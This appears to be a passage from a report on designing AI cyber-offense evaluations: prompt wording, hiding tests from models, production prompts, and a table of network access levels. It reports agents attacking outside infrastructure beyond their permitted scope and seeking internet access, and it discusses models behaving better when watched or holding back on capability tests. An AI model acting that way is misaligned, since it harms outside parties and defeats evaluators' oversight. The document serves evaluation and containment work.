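Hiding a test from the model matters more when the test measures behavior than when it measures ability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave given the chance. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual, which spoils the second kind of test. A test of hacking ability mainly needs the model to try its best. The model may hold back if it thinks a high score will have unwelcome consequences, but a false statement about the network does not prevent that.

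A false statement about the network can also make a real system look fake, as Anthropic's incidents showed. If a lab often gives models false descriptions, the models may learn to distrust true ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The model also needs to be told truthfully what it is permitted to do. When Anthropic replayed the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued significantly less often. It already knew that the company was real, so telling it only that the internet was real might not have helped.

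AISI's incident is a reason to doubt Anthropic's view in July that its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The prompt in that incident identified the permitted networks and named several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, yet agents still acted against outsiders. However, it didn't say how agents could use the internet, so the incident wasn't a full test of clear instructions.

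A good prompt would list the machines the agent may attack, forbid contact with anything else, and include instructions for when the target stops responding. It doesn't have to describe the firewall or reveal what the evaluation measures. The risk that mentioning the internet will encourage an agent to look for it seems small, because agents at OpenAI looked for it without any such hint.

### Whether production prompts change the score

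In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness that its customers use, instead of the light prompt it gives research models, could cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The customer instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

That is a large fall in attacks for an easy change, but OpenAI doesn't report what happened to the models' scores. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

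Instructions to avoid harm could lower measured ability by reducing cheating, which would make the score more accurate. But they may also lead a model to refuse to write an exploit that the task legitimately requires. The score would then understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker who controls the prompt would leave those instructions out.

A lab could find out by running both versions on the roughly 700 ExploitGym tasks that some model has solved, counting only solutions that use the intended flaw. With one attempt at each task and a success rate near half, chance could separate the two scores by about five percentage points. With several attempts per task, the lab could detect smaller differences. It should also change the prompt and the harness one at a time.

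If the stronger instructions don't reduce legitimate solutions, the lab has little reason to run hacking evaluations without them. If they do, the lab could try a narrower prompt that restricts where the agent may attack without discouraging attacks on permitted targets. It would still have to run that evaluation in its most closed network.

Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks wouldn't make the firewall unnecessary during training. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of hacking runs attacked outside infrastructure under a light prompt. The production setup would reduce that to 1 in 2,000 runs. Thirty training steps at Xiaomi's scale, with about 1,000 security runs in each, would still produce about 15 attacks.

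### Levels of access

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and the table applies that rule to every kind of access a task might need. The table omits open internet access because each legitimate need has a narrower solution. Live pages and real targets are suitable only for evaluations, where a person can watch each run and stop it.

| Task type | Access | Reason that staff must record |
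|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a supplied program | None; the image contains everything | None, because this is the default |
| Capture-the-flag task in which choosing tools is part of the skill | Read-only package snapshot | Which tools the task needs, and why they can't all go in the image |
| Searching open-source software for unknown flaws | Local copy of the code | Which project, and which member of staff will report any flaws to its developers |
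| Attack across several machines | Cyber range, with a package snapshot if needed | Which machines are in scope, and what the intended route to the goal is |
| Research into a file format or a published flaw | Stored web pages, without those that give away the answer | Which documents the agent needs |
| Campaign that involves publishing, messaging or opening accounts | Simulated services inside the cluster | Which skill depends on each service, and how detailed the imitation must be |
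| Task that depends on a current web page | Live, read-only access to named pages through the proxy | Why a stored copy or an imitation would fail, and who will watch the run |
| Attack on a real system with its owner's consent | Only the addresses that the owner has listed | Written consent from the owner and any hosting company, and who can stop the run |
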